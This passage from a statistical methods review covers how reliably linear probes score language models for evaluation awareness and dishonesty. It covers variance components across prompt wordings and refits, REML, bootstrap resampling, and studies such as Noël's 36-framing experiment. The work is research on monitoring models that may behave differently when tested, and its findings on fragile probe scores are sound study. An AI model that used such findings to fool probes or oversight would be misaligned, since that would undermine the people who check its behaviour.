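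σ²_Δ = σ²_δ + σ²_w/*n_w* + σ²_r/*n_r* + σ²_wr/(*n_w* *n_r*)

Φ = σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²_Δ)

This adds 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.02 to the error, so Φ = 0.40/1.00 = 0.40 for one wording and one refit. Φ cannot exceed Eρ², and the gap depends on how far wordings and refits shift all the models together. If σ²_w were 0.50 instead of 0.10, Φ would fall to 0.29 but Eρ² would stay at 0.465.

The standard error of a single score's level is the square root of σ²_Δ, here 0.77. This is larger than the typical difference between a model and the average model, which is the square root of σ²_m, here 0.63.

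### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation

The mean-square equations above require a complete table. Suppose one model has no scores under two of the wordings, because its chat template has no place for a system instruction. If those wordings tend to raise scores, the model's average will look low because those scores are missing. Nested designs have their own mean-square equations, but these also become harder to use when the groups are unequal, and model lineages rarely have the same number of checkpoints.

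Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) handles both problems. It treats each effect as a draw from a normal distribution with an unknown variance, and finds the set of variances that makes the observed scores most probable, after correcting for the fact that the overall mean was estimated from the same data. Without this correction the variance estimates would be too small, just as dividing a sum of squares by *n* instead of *n* − 1 underestimates a variance. In a complete, balanced design, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares, as long as none of those estimates is negative.

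Researchers fit such models with mixed-model software. In lme4, the R package that Messing uses, the formula for the crossed design is

```
score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|wording) + (1|refit)
          + (1|model:wording) + (1|model:refit) + (1|wording:refit)
```

The first 1 is the overall mean. Each bracketed term adds a random shift for every level of one effect, and the residual needs no term. A fixed facet, such as the layer, goes into the formula without brackets.

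If refits are nested within models, the researcher drops `(1|refit)` and `(1|wording:refit)`, and `(1|model:refit)` then estimates the refit and model-by-refit variance together. If the wordings are pairs of framings, as in Noël's design, each wording term splits into three terms, for the evaluation framing, the deployment framing and their combination.

Leaving out `(1|model:wording)` is probably the most damaging mistake. Most of the model-by-wording interaction then ends up in the residual, and any later calculation would wrongly treat it as error that more refits could average out.

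A Bayesian analysis fits the same model but gives each variance a prior distribution and returns a range of plausible values for each component. Stanford AIMS Lab contrasts this with empirical Bayes, which keeps only the best-supported value. The researcher can get an interval for Eρ² by computing it for every plausible set of components. A Bayesian analysis is more useful when there are few models or when a component is close to zero. The prior strongly influences the results in these cases, so the researcher should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results. Missing scores alone don't require a Bayesian analysis, because REML can handle them.

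### Earlier uses in machine learning

Researchers applied mixed models to this kind of problem in machine learning some years before anyone applied them to probes. *DECoVaC* (2019) models the effects of the model, optimiser, hyperparameter settings, random seed and rerun on performance. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) made a broader case for the approach in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, presented at ICLR. They argue that repeating a result under the same settings supports conclusions only about those settings, and that researchers should vary the settings and measure their contributions.

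Hagmann and colleagues' main example is a method for fine-tuning a text summariser. On news articles, the method's best run scored 44.72 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the baseline's best run scored 44.15. They then trained the method under all 30 combinations of three regularisation strengths, two types of noise and five seeds. Its average score was 41.06, below the baseline.

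Regularisation strength accounted for 15.0% of the variance in ROUGE-1 and the seed for only 0.7%, so rerunning one setting with more seeds would not have exposed the problem.

Hagmann and colleagues also define a reliability coefficient, φ, which has the same structure as Φ and takes the individual text to be summarised as its object of measurement. Texts accounted for 55.8% of the variance, so ROUGE-1 is moderately reliable for telling which texts the system summarises well, but this does not show that it ranks systems reliably. Their table of components has no interaction between text and regularisation strength, so the 27.1% residual includes that interaction. It may not be negligible, because for the related measure ROUGE-2 they found that the effect of regularisation strength depended on how easy the text was to read.

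By 2026 researchers were applying the same methods to pipelines in which one language model judges the output of another. Messing analysed a safety benchmark and attributed 43.8% of the error variance in its average score to the choice of judge model, and 16.7% to judges disagreeing about particular items. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. These percentages cannot be compared with shares of the variance of single scores, because averaging over 141 items had already reduced the item-level noise.

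Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, decompose an error instead of a score. They asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared each rating with a measure of how much the teacher's pupils learned. They then decomposed the squared difference, using a design that crosses transcripts, rubric items, models and prompts. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of it, which suggests that most of the error would remain after switching to another model or a better prompt.

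All these studies analyse what models write or how well they perform. Their estimation methods apply unchanged to probe scores, but there is no reason to expect the variance components to be similar in size.

### Negative, zero and unstable estimates

Because the mean-square method subtracts one quantity from another, it can produce a negative variance estimate. If the model-by-refit mean square in the example had been 0.09 instead of 0.36, the estimate of σ²_mr would have been −0.005. A negative estimate usually means that the true component is close to zero and chance has pushed the estimate below zero. A large negative estimate, however, suggests that the additive model is wrong for the data.

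Researchers normally set small negative estimates to zero. This does little harm in a single study, but it biases the average estimate across many studies upwards, because it raises the negative estimates without lowering the positive ones. Even if a group of models did not differ, many studies of them would produce a positive estimate of σ²_m and therefore some apparent reliability.

Mixed-model software normally restricts REML variance estimates to zero or above, so an estimate that would have been negative is reported as zero, the boundary of the permitted range. A zero estimate therefore does not show that the component is absent. In Noël's seven-model analysis, the estimated variance between model families was zero, but it rose to 21.5% of the total variance when he added the three small SmolLM2 models, though much of that rise may reflect model size.

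The boundary also affects significance tests. The usual likelihood-ratio test compares the fit of the model with and without a component, and the p-value comes from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that this is wrong when testing whether a variance is zero, because the estimate can depart from zero in only one direction. The correct reference is an equal mixture of that chi-squared distribution and a fixed value of zero, which halves the p-value. A test statistic of 2.71 gives p = 0.10 by the usual method and 0.05 by the correct one.

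A single unusual condition can make a variance component large. Messing studied four prompt wordings for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found that terms involving wording made up 2.7% of the error variance in the average score. Messing had excluded a fifth wording because it changed the answer format. It omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Including this wording and scoring the truncated responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. A researcher who finds a large σ²_w or σ²_mw should therefore look at the scores for each wording before drawing conclusions about wording in general.

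The hardest problem to fix is a shortage of models. In the invented example, the estimate of σ²_mw has 35 degrees of freedom, but the estimate of σ²_m depends mainly on a mean square with only seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of models. Assuming normal effects, the 95% interval for σ²_m runs from about 0.14 to 1.85 around the estimate of 0.40, even if every other component is known exactly. The corresponding range for Eρ² with one wording and one refit is 0.23 to 0.80. Adding wordings or refits would hardly narrow it. With 40 models and the same mean squares, the range would be 0.35 to 0.60.

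A large number of scores can make this weakness easy to miss. Anand's study estimated between-system variance from 350,000 judgments, but the estimate was imprecise. The main panel had only 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how bad the problem can be with real data. It reports 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks, with each model used directly and through three scaffolds. After exclusions, one model had no results on one benchmark, so the mean-square analysis covered five models and 80 cells, each containing the proportion of safe responses. The estimated variance between models was about 0.00069 (a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the total variance.

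These components gave the coefficient of 0.251. Its interval, 0.000 to 0.879, is the middle 95% of the results from drawing five models with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the coefficient each time. The coefficient exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the draws. The estimate was almost as sensitive to the choice of data and method. It rose to 0.58 without the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), fell to 0.00 on the data before exclusions, and was 0.37 when using REML made it possible to include the sixth model again. *Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that a single composite score should not decide whether a model is deployed. It does not claim that such a score has no reliability, which would be more than five models can support.

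### What a bootstrap must resample

A bootstrap simulates repeating the study, so it has to resample whatever a new study would sample again. For a coefficient that describes differences between models, this means resampling models and keeping all of each model's scores together.

Resampling the invented example's 240 scores one at a time would treat the 30 scores from each model as independent evidence about how models differ. It would also break up the crossed table, because some cells would appear several times and others not at all. *The Dice Roll Method* resamples whole model-by-prompt cells 2,000 times. This suits its analysis, where the cell is the only random effect. It would not suit the crossed probe design, because all the cells for one model share that model's effect.

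A draw of eight models with replacement typically includes only about five distinct ones. Because duplicates don't differ from one another, every component that involves models comes out one eighth too small on average. Multiplying these components by 8/7 corrects this. Eρ² needs little correction, because its numerator and its error shrink in the same proportion.

Resampling only the models treats the six wordings as fixed. If the conclusion should hold for new wordings, the researcher must also resample the wordings and use the score for each combination of resampled model and resampled wording. Six wordings give only a rough estimate of how much a new set would change the result. If each wording pairs an evaluation framing with a deployment framing, the researcher should resample the two types of framing separately.

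Resampling only the scoring prompts gives a narrower interval than any of these, and one that is easy to overinterpret. Messing measured the consequences with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Standard 95% intervals, computed with one judge and one prompt wording, contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra matches had narrowed the interval around the average for one combination of judge and wording. More scoring prompts would likewise narrow the interval around a probe's AUROC for one wording, without bringing it closer to the average over wordings.

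Anand uses a parametric bootstrap, which avoids duplicated models. Each of the 600 to 800 repetitions draws new effects from normal distributions with the estimated variances, builds a new table of the same shape and estimates the components again. The method depends on the effects being roughly normal, and it fails when the estimated σ²_m is zero, because the simulated models then never differ.

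With only a few models, it also helps to repeat the analysis with each one left out in turn, as *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* does. Messing applied the same check to the judges of the safety benchmark. The terms involving judges made up 73% of the variance with the full panel, and between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out, so no single judge produced the result. If removing one model from a probe study halves the coefficient, the apparent reliability comes mostly from that model being unlike the rest.

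## How much prompt wording contributes

Noël's experiment is the most direct test so far of how the wording of the prompts used to build a probe affects its score. He changes the framing around each task but keeps the tasks, the scoring items and the scoring method the same.

### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Each framing is a short paragraph that comes before a task. The evaluation framings present the task as part of a monitored oversight trial, a red-team exercise, a benchmark, a certification, a rubric-based assessment or a leaderboard. The deployment framings present it as part of a private chat, a programming tool, an agent's unfinished job, a support service, an advice service or a production API (the interface through which an app calls the model). Pairing every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gives the 36 wordings.

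For each wording and each layer, Noël builds a difference-of-means direction and projects the 400 scoring items onto it. The items come from the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used. The probe score is

score = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

so it lies between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the AUROC is 0.62 at layer 20 and 0.33 at layer 5, and closer to 0.5 everywhere else. The score is then 0.17 and comes from layer 5.

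The four Qwen2.5 models in the main analysis have 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The design uses four blocks of 100 scoring items and produces 576 scores. Its facets are wording and scoring items. Refits are not a facet because Noël builds each direction once from the same tasks.

### The trend with model size changes sign

Researchers have used scores like these to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. With Noël's wordings, the answer depends on which framing he compares with the oversight trial. When he compares it with an agent's unfinished job, the scores rise with model size, from 0.170 to 0.176, 0.189 and 0.217. When he compares it with a private chat, the smallest model scores highest, at 0.242, and the other three score 0.187, 0.186 and 0.188 in order of size.

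The table gives the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size for all 36 wordings.

| Evaluation framing | Private chat | Programming tool | Agent's job | Support | Advice | Production API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight trial | −0.82 | +0.48 | +0.94 | +0.09 | +0.69 | −0.02 |
| Red-team exercise | −0.99 | −0.74 | +0.09 | +0.41 | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Benchmark | 0.00 | −0.99 | −0.67 | +0.08 | −0.54 | +0.67 |
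| Certification | −0.94 | −0.80 | +0.25 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| Rubric | −0.70 | +0.51 | +0.70 | +0.03 | +0.28 | +0.61 |
| Leaderboard | −0.17 | +0.41 | +0.68 | +0.50 | +0.89 | −0.03 |

The correlations range from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Every row contains both signs, so for any evaluation framing, the choice of deployment framing could reverse the trend. Every column also contains both signs, although in the private chat column five correlations are negative and the sixth is barely above zero.

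This range could arise by chance, because a correlation based on four models is very unstable. If the scores were unrelated to model size and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely. Thirty-six independent draws would typically span about −0.95 to +0.95, close to the range in the table. Noël makes a similar point about the signs. If each trend were random and symmetric around zero, there would still be an 83% chance that every one of the six evaluation framings showed both signs.

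He therefore checks whether each wording gives the same trend on different scoring items. He splits the 400 items into random halves 20 times and calculates the slope of score against size in each half. The slopes from the two halves correlate at 0.776. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a full test from the correlation between its halves, gives 0.874 for the full set. The slopes have the same sign in both halves 70% of the time, and 98% of the time for the quarter of wordings with the steepest slopes.

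So the differences between wordings are mostly real and not an accident of which items Noël scored. But the split uses the same four models throughout, so a wording with a correlation of +0.94 reliably ranks these four by size but might not rank four others that way. The split shows a stable interaction between wording and model, which need not be a trend with size.

### How the variance divides

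Differences between the models account for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores, so the coefficients are very low. Noël estimates a generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) of 0.018 and a dependability coefficient (Φ) of 0.014 for a study with one wording and one sample of scoring items, the usual design in this research. Two laboratories that scored these four models, each with its own wording, should expect almost no correlation between their results.

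Most of the error in the ranking comes from the interaction between model and wording. Its variance component is 13.4 times as large as the component for the interaction between model and scoring items. Eρ² would rise from 0.018 to only 0.021 with unlimited scoring items and one wording, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings and the existing items. Wordings or items that shift all the models together add only about 30% to the error, so Φ is not much lower than Eρ².

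The problem is visible in the rankings, without estimating any variance components. The smallest model has the highest score under 11 of the 36 wordings and the largest model under 14. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, is 0.066. Noël obtained a median W of 0.740 in simulated studies of the same shape in which the models truly differed. He adds that W is not independent evidence, since it depends on the same interaction between model and wording. Its advantage is that readers can calculate it themselves.

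When he averages over the wordings, the four models' scores differ by no more than 0.023. Differences can be much larger in studies that use a single wording. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used one set of prompts to build probes for 11 models, including these four. The AUROCs for the four were 0.711, 0.791, 0.792 and 0.690, a spread of 0.102. The two spreads are not strictly comparable because Manek built the probes differently, from answers to direct questions. Still, a large share of a published difference this size could be specific to one set of prompts.

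### Why the two sets of framings need separate terms

A flat analysis, which treats the 36 wordings as separate draws, raises the coefficient for the full design from 0.257 to 0.629. According to Noël's formula for the bias, it leaves out six sevenths of the error from each of the two sets of framings (the two arms of the contrast).

Each arm adds error to a model's average equal to the variance of the models' reactions to the arm's framings, divided by the number of framings, 6. The arm has 5 degrees of freedom and the list of 36 wordings has 35, so the flat analysis misses 1 − 5/35, or 6/7, of that error. The total bias is the sum of the missed error from both arms. It can't be negative, so the flat analysis underestimates the error whenever models react differently to the framings in either arm.

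An invented example shows where the missing error goes. Suppose the variance between models is 0.02, the models' reactions to evaluation framings have a variance of 0.12, their reactions to deployment framings have 0.06, and their reactions to particular combinations have 0.36. Leaving scoring items aside, the error in a model's average is

0.12/6 + 0.06/6 + 0.36/36 = 0.04

The averages therefore have a variance of 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, and the coefficient is 0.02/0.06, or 0.33. A flat analysis estimates the error at only 0.014. It subtracts this from 0.06 and counts the remaining 0.046, which includes the error it missed, as variance between models, so the coefficient rises to 0.76.

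Readers can't make this correction from the 36 prompts and their scores alone. They also need to know how the researcher constructed the prompts, so a study that builds wordings from parts should publish the parts.

Noël also finds that the models differ more in how they react to the evaluation framings than to the deployment framings. The variance of their reactions is 7.4 times as large for evaluation framings, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 52.8. This supports keeping the two arms separate, but the interval is too wide to show with any precision how much they differ.

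### Directions from different wordings

Prompt wording changes the probe's direction as well as its score. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0.

Noël compares directions in ten models from four families. When he keeps the wording and builds two directions from separate halves of the tasks, their cosine is 0.9995. When he changes the wording, the cosine averages 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees, so the directions are related but clearly different.

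The agreement of 0.9995 between halves is due in large part to how Noël builds his probes. Every prompt for a given wording contains the same two framings, and the task is identical on both sides of the subtraction, so most of what remains is the effect of the framing text. A direction built from a single task has a cosine of 0.9925 with the one built from all the tasks. Manek used question-and-answer pairs whose text varies from pair to pair, and there a direction built from one pair has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full one. Near-perfect agreement between halves may therefore not carry over to other methods.

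He also divides the variance of the directions by source. All 36 wordings share 27.3%, the evaluation framing accounts for 39.9% and the deployment framing for 31.5%. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 for two wordings with no framing in common. The average cosine of 0.3749 is higher because some of the pairs share a framing.

The result doesn't depend much on the pooling method. Averaging over all tokens might exaggerate a framing's influence, because a framing contains many words. Using only the last token instead gives a cosine of 0.9835 within a wording and 0.3520 across wordings.

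Research on steering vectors has found similar disagreement. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and they often compute it with the same difference of means. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares vectors built from the same datasets but with different prompt types, such as those with or without worked examples, or with the answer already filled in. The cosines between these vectors range from 0.07 to 0.86. Very similar prompt types give 0.61 to 0.86, and the lowest values come from comparing prompts that include the answer with prompts that stop before it. The study suggests that these values are low because producing an answer and producing the next token after it require different computations. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect where in the text researchers read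 the activations.

Two directions with a low cosine can still give similar scores. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), compares how well the different vectors work. Their effectiveness often correlates above 0.8 across datasets, so vectors that point in quite different directions tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The agreement is much less consistent across individual samples, where the effectiveness of vectors from prompts with five worked examples correlates negatively with that of many others. The effect of prompt type again depends on the object of measurement, since it hardly matters for ranking datasets by how steerable they are but matters a good deal for ranking single samples. The cosines alone would not have revealed this, so for Noël's probes the variance components are better evidence of unreliable scores than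 the geometry.

### Replications and the shortage of models

Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3, a later generation of the same family, and four sizes of OLMo-2, from a different developer. He ran Qwen3 twice, first with its chat template set for ordinary answers and then with it set for "thinking" before answering.

| Ladder | Models | Variance due to model | Eρ² | Model × wording divided by model × items | Correlations with size |
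|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 | −0.988 to +0.939 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 | −0.622 to +0.999 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 6 | 2.3% | 0.053 | 9.1 | −0.654 to +0.977 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 | −0.843 to +0.995 |

The table gives 0.012 for Qwen2.5, and the main analysis gives 0.018. Noël explains that he recalculated the figure over all 36 wordings to make the ladders comparable, and that the main text follows its own convention. The difference is probably due to the number of scoring items. In the recalculation, Φ for Qwen2.5 is 0.008, which equals the model's 0.8% share of the variance, as it would when a score comes from one wording and one block of 100 items. His other coefficients imply that a score from one wording and all four blocks would have an Eρ² of about 0.018.

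On every ladder, the interaction between model and wording is larger than the variance between models, and the trend is positive with some wordings and negative with others. For Qwen3, four of the six evaluation framings give the same sign with every deployment framing, so the trend depends more on the evaluation framing than on the deployment framing. For OLMo-2, 83% of the wordings give a positive trend, so a researcher who picked one at random would have about a one in six chance of getting a negative trend.

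The size of the coefficient is much less certain. The main Qwen2.5 results come from four models, which gives three degrees of freedom. Assuming normal effects and treating the error components as known, the 95% interval for the full design's 0.257 runs from 0 to about 0.95. By the same rough calculation, the interval for one wording's 0.018 runs from 0 to a little under 0.5. Noël acknowledges the very few degrees of freedom and doesn't treat the spread from 0.012 to 0.263 across the ladders as a finding. For the same reason, OLMo-2's higher coefficient is not good evidence that its models are easier to rank.

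The reversals among the four Qwen2.5 models need no such caution, because they are facts about those models, but it is uncertain how far other models would behave in the same way. Four sizes of one family are also likely to be more alike than models from different developers, so a more varied group could have a larger variance between models. Noël's seven-model analysis gives little support for this, since it estimates zero variance between families. It also attributes 9.3% of the total variance to the interaction between family and wording, which means that some wordings favour some families. Testing a single wording can't show which wordings favour which families.

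### Did unusually varied wordings create the variance?

Noël replies to this objection that his 36 wordings include current practice, because two published correlations, one positive and one negative, lie within the range those wordings produce. But that range, from −0.988 to +0.939, covers 96% of possible correlations, which weakens this reply because almost any published value would fall inside it.

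The two studies also don't seem to have chosen their wordings independently. The positive correlation, +0.600, comes from Chaudhary and colleagues' paper, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, which used the 203 contrastive entries from Nguyen and colleagues unchanged. The negative correlation, about −0.55 across 11 models, comes from a table by Manek, who also followed the Nguyen team's method and built the probes from 203 pairs, apparently the same ones. If so, the wording of these pairs can't explain why the two trends have opposite signs, though the studies may have put the pairs into different templates. The main analyses also have no models in common, because Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen and the two studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama. Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, although he says that the two slopes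 weren't directly comparable.

In the shared set, the two entries in a pair differ only in the answer. None of his 36 wordings works this way, so strictly speaking, they don't include current practice.

The wordings themselves are a better defence. Noël prints the three deployment framings that he contrasts with the oversight trial to show the reversal. They describe an agent partway through a job, a production service answering an app, and a private conversation. All three say that nobody is grading the model, and all read like something a researcher might write. Even among these three, the correlation with size ranges from +0.94 to −0.82.

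The three framings still describe different situations, so the wording component mixes phrasing with situation. Noël measures the effect of the choices researchers are free to make when they write a contrast, which is the relevant quantity for comparing published scores. This effect is probably larger than the effect of paraphrasing a single situation, which his design can't estimate.

### Rewording the prompts that the probe scores

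Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports a severe failure when the scoring prompts were paraphrased instead of the building prompts.

Zolfaghari trained an "honest" and a "dishonest" version of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, the first on correct answers to questions and the second on plausible wrong answers. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional weights called an adapter. A linear probe distinguished the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every model on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

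Zolfaghari next reworded 106 held-out questions in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the questions into another language and back. The original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the training questions were phrased.

The controls are too weak for that conclusion because the study doesn't report a score for the same 106 questions in their original wording, obtained with the same adapters. The main experiment provides a partial substitute. Keeping all the examples of a question on the same side of the train-test split lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.0192, so new questions alone are not a serious problem for the probe. But this check used the main experiment's adapters, and Zolfaghari warns that the adapters in the paraphrase experiment may have had different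 training settings, because the original computing environment was lost.

Changing adapters could matter a great deal. In another control, Zolfaghari trained two adapters on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. Each adapter evidently changes the activations in its own detectable way. The honesty probe could have learned such differences between its own two adapters, and it would then fail on a new pair whatever the wording. Zolfaghari argues that the adapter and honesty signals are largely separate, because the direction that distinguishes the random adapters has a cosine below 0.05 with the honesty direction. However, each pair of adapters may differ in its own way, in which case the cosine would be low even if the honesty probe relied only on those differences.

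Two other results also suggest that phrasing is not the cause. First, the same kind of probe transferred almost perfectly to MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on other subjects, with AUROCs above 0.99 for four of the five models. A probe that handles entirely different questions is unlikely to fail on paraphrases of familiar ones. Second, replacing a few words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the whole question and back. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the AUROCs were 0.587 and 0.579. If phrasing were the cause, the smaller changes should have lowered it less. With 106 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.04, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but the similarity is consistent with a cause common to all three tests, such as a change of adapter.

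*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* provides better evidence that wording in the scored prompts matters. Rewriting deployment prompts in benchmark format made a standard probe misclassify nearly all of them. However, this changed the prompts' format as well as their phrasing. The effect of ordinary paraphrases of the scored prompts on a probe for a disposition remains largely unmeasured.

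### Cases where wording matters less

Clear examples of a disposition probe that still works after paraphrasing are hard to find. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) provide a fairly close example in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They tested whether a linear probe can use a sentence's activations to predict how the model would answer a question about it. For truthfulness, they worded the question in three ways, with the answers True/False, Valid/Invalid and Yes/No. The probes worked about equally well with all three wordings for Llama-3.1-8B, but their performance varied substantially for Gemma-2-2B, especially in the earlier layers.

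Llama's robustness is encouraging, but Valer and colleagues trained a new probe for each wording. The probe's input activations come from the sentence without the question, so rewording the question changes only the answers that the probe must predict. Their result therefore shows that the information remains easy to read with a linear probe, but not that probes built with different wordings give the same scores.

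*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) tests a function fitted on one prompt wording on another. The function predicts how activations change when one prompt replaces another. The study fits it with a paraphrase of the new prompt and tests it on the original wording, using items left out of the fitting. In one set of results, functions fitted on paraphrases do nearly as well as those fitted on the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, they come close mainly in the deeper layers.

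This function is not a disposition probe, and the study does not compare scores across models. But together with the Gemma result, it suggests that wording has more influence in early layers. In Manek's study, the highest AUROCs for the two largest Qwen2.5 models came from the first few layers, so a score taken from the best layer could come from the layers where wording has the most effect. A researcher could test this by repeating Noël's analysis at one fixed middle layer for each model and comparing the variance components. Noël tested only a milder restriction, which left out the first and last layers, and could not tell whether it made the comparison between models more or less reliable.

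## How much refitting the probe contributes

Refitting a probe with the same wording rarely gives exactly the same score. The difference is usually much smaller than the differences Noël found between wordings. Its size depends on what the researcher changed in the refit and on which prompts the probe is scoring.

### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Running the program again with the same seed repeats the same "random" choices, and a new seed gives new ones. Researchers often report that a result is stable across seeds, but this can mean quite different things, because a program that fits probes may use random numbers for several purposes:

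- the weights the probe has before training starts
- the order in which the training examples arrive, usually in small batches
- the subsample of building prompts that the probe trains on
- the split between training prompts and test prompts

If the researcher picks the layer that scores best on held-out prompts, a new seed can change the split and therefore the layer. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) probed 11 language models for whether an answer is correct. In one model, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at layer 23. Switching between neighbouring layers would normally change the AUROC much less.

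Larger probes use random numbers in more places. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe of about 25 million parameters to find the separate claims in a model's answer and estimate how uncertain each one is. The seed can affect the parameters' starting values and which pairs of claims are sampled for comparison during training. The probe's AUROC ranges from 0.908 to 0.944 across five language models, so a seed effect of 0.01 or 0.02 could change the order of some of them.

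Refitting with different starting weights tests only the fitting algorithm, not how the probe would change with new training prompts. A new train-test split changes the scoring prompts along with the probe, which mixes two facets. To measure the effect of refitting alone, the researcher should set aside the scoring prompts first and use the same ones for every refit.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran a whole set of probe experiments twice with the same seed and got identical accuracies. He points out that this confirms the program is deterministic but doesn't show how much the probes would change with another seed.

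### Probes with one solution and probes with many

For some probes, the starting weights make no difference. Regularised logistic regression chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

L(*w*, *b*) = Σ log(1 + e^(−*y*ᵢ(*w·x*ᵢ + *b*))) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

where *y*ᵢ is +1 for a test prompt and −1 for a deployment prompt, and λ is a positive number that controls the penalty on large weights. This function is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Suppose two different probes both achieved the lowest possible loss. Strict convexity would give the probe halfway between them an even lower loss, which is a contradiction. There is therefore only one best probe for a given set of prompts, and any algorithm that runs until it reaches the minimum will find it. A new seed for the starting weights or the batch order then changes only the last few decimal places.

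The argument fails without the penalty. An activation vector often has thousands of numbers, and a training set may have only a few hundred prompts, so a linear probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly. Once it does, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum and the final probe depends on where training started and when it stopped.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) fit probes of this kind in *Encoded but Not Decoded*. They use 48 sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", and the probe has to identify who is leaving. They train the logistic probe for a fixed 100 passes through the data with no penalty on the weights, so the random seed can affect the result even though the probe is linear.

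The loss of a probe with several layers has many minima, and the starting weights can affect which one training reaches. Two such probes may therefore agree on the training prompts but disagree on others. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) mostly use a small four-layer probe of this kind to predict whether a language model's answer is reliable.

### Drawing new training samples

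Researchers often refit a probe on random subsamples of their existing prompts to imitate drawing a new training sample. Suppose there are 200 building prompts and each refit uses a random 85% of them, or 170. A prompt in one subsample has an 85% chance of being in another, so two subsamples share about 145 of their 170 prompts. The refits agree partly because they share most of their data.

For a simple average, we can calculate the size of this effect exactly. If each subsample contains a fraction *f* of the pool, the variance between subsample averages is 1 − *f* times the variance between averages of new samples of the same size. With *f* = 0.85, the observed variance is 15% of the variance with new samples, and the observed standard deviation is about 39% of the corresponding standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.005 between refits would become about 0.013 with new samples.

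Dividing the variance by 1 − *f* should also work roughly for a probe score that changes smoothly with the training data. It is less reliable when the score comes from the best of many layers, because a small change in the data can change which layer is selected.

Overlap also inflates the estimated variance between models. The prompts that the subsamples share affect each model's score the same way in every refit, so their effect looks like a stable property of the model. In the invented study of 8 models, the model-by-refit component was 0.04. With 85% subsamples, the researcher would estimate it as 0.006 and count the other 0.034 as variance between models. If the remaining components stayed the same, the generalizability coefficient for one wording and one refit would rise from 0.465 to 0.505.

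Cross-validation has the same problem. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share 75% of their items. In leave-one-out cross-validation with 48 items, they share 46 of 47.

A bootstrap sample avoids most of the bias by drawing 200 prompts from the 200 with replacement. Two bootstrap samples share many prompts but contain different numbers of copies of each, which restores the missing variation. For a simple average, the variance between bootstrap samples almost equals the variance between new samples of 200 prompts.

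If the building prompts come in pairs that share a task, the researcher should resample whole pairs. The researcher should also keep all copies of a prompt on the same side of any split used to choose a layer or a penalty, because otherwise some of the prompts used to test the probe are ones it was fitted to.

The simplest alternative is to divide the 200 prompts into separate samples, such as five sets of 40. This leaves no overlap to correct for, but the spread in scores then describes probes built from 40 prompts, which may be worse as well as more variable than probes built from 200. When Cho and colleagues classified GPT-2's activations by their distance from the two group averages, the AUROC was 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100.

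| Method, from a pool of 200 | Prompts in each refit | Prompts shared by two refits | Variance of an average, relative to new samples of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 85% subsamples | 170 | 85% | 0.15 |
| Random halves | 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Bootstrap | 200, about 127 of them distinct | 63% of the distinct prompts | About 1 |
| Five disjoint samples | 40 | None | 1 |

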